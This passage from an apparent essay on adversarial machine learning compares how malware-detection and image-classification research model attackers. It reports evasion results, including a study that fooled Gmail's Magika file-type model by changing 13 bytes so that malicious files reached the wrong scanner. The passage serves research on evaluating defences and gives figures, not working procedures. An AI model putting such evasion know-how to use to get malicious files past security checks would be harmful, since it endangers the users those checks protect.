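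They kept the feature-space attacker partly because every existing defence for this type of model assumed it and had been tested only on images, and partly to compare it directly with the realistic attacker. Without a defence, the feature-space attack succeeded 100% of the time and the realistic one 13%. The best defences reduced these rates to 3.2% and 5.1%, but each worked only against the kind of attack it was built for. A developer who tested only with the inherited attacker could have reported a near-perfect defence that offered no protection against altered programs.

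*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., October 2025) went further and tested a system in daily use. Gmail used a model called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. The attacker wanted Magika to send a malicious file to the wrong one. White-box access was realistic because Google had published the model and Gmail used the same version. By changing 13 bytes of a file, the attacker could fool Magika in 90% of cases. The paper mostly measured success against Magika alone, but also demonstrated, with Gmail's permission, that a file could get past the whole system.

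One malware-detection paper explains why the reasons for limiting changes to images and text don't apply to malware. People decide what a picture shows, and they may notice if someone has altered it heavily. But a file is malicious because of what it does, and a change of 100 bytes is not necessarily more obvious than a change of 10. The paper still counts changed bytes, but it uses the count to measure the attacker's effort and compare defences, not to limit what the attacker may do. Against its defence, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time, and Google put the defence into use.

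### Why the limit was easier to drop

Without the small-perturbation rule, image researchers can't score attacks automatically, but malware researchers can run the altered program to see whether it still works. Harmful text can't be tested this way, and the closest equivalent in LLM research is AgentDojo's automatic check of its simulated accounts.

Running a program is an imperfect check because no general method can decide whether two programs always behave the same way, so researchers rely on a limited number of tests. Running programs is also slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed about 45 seconds to produce one realistic malware example, compared with 0.002 seconds for an unrealistic one, and had to run the realistic attack in isolation to protect their computers. Training a defence takes many examples, which may be why defences have stayed in feature space more than attacks have.

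Malware researchers could also compare their assumptions with real attackers. Malware authors were already rewriting their programs to avoid detection, whereas Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case of an attacker who needed invisible changes to an image. Sec-SVM was meant to stop malware authors, so an attack that ignored the limit on changed features was a fair test of it. Image defences, by contrast, often claimed to work only within a limit on changes to the image.

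The critics' own influence on the field is harder to judge. Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and Lorenzo Cavallaro all worked on *TESSERACT*, the four constraints and *Dos and Don'ts*, and Pierazzi and Cavallaro also worked on the antivirus study, so much of the evidence for reform comes from one connected group. The Gmail study and the 2026 paper come from other teams. The newer attacker model has therefore spread beyond that group, but two papers can't show how widely.
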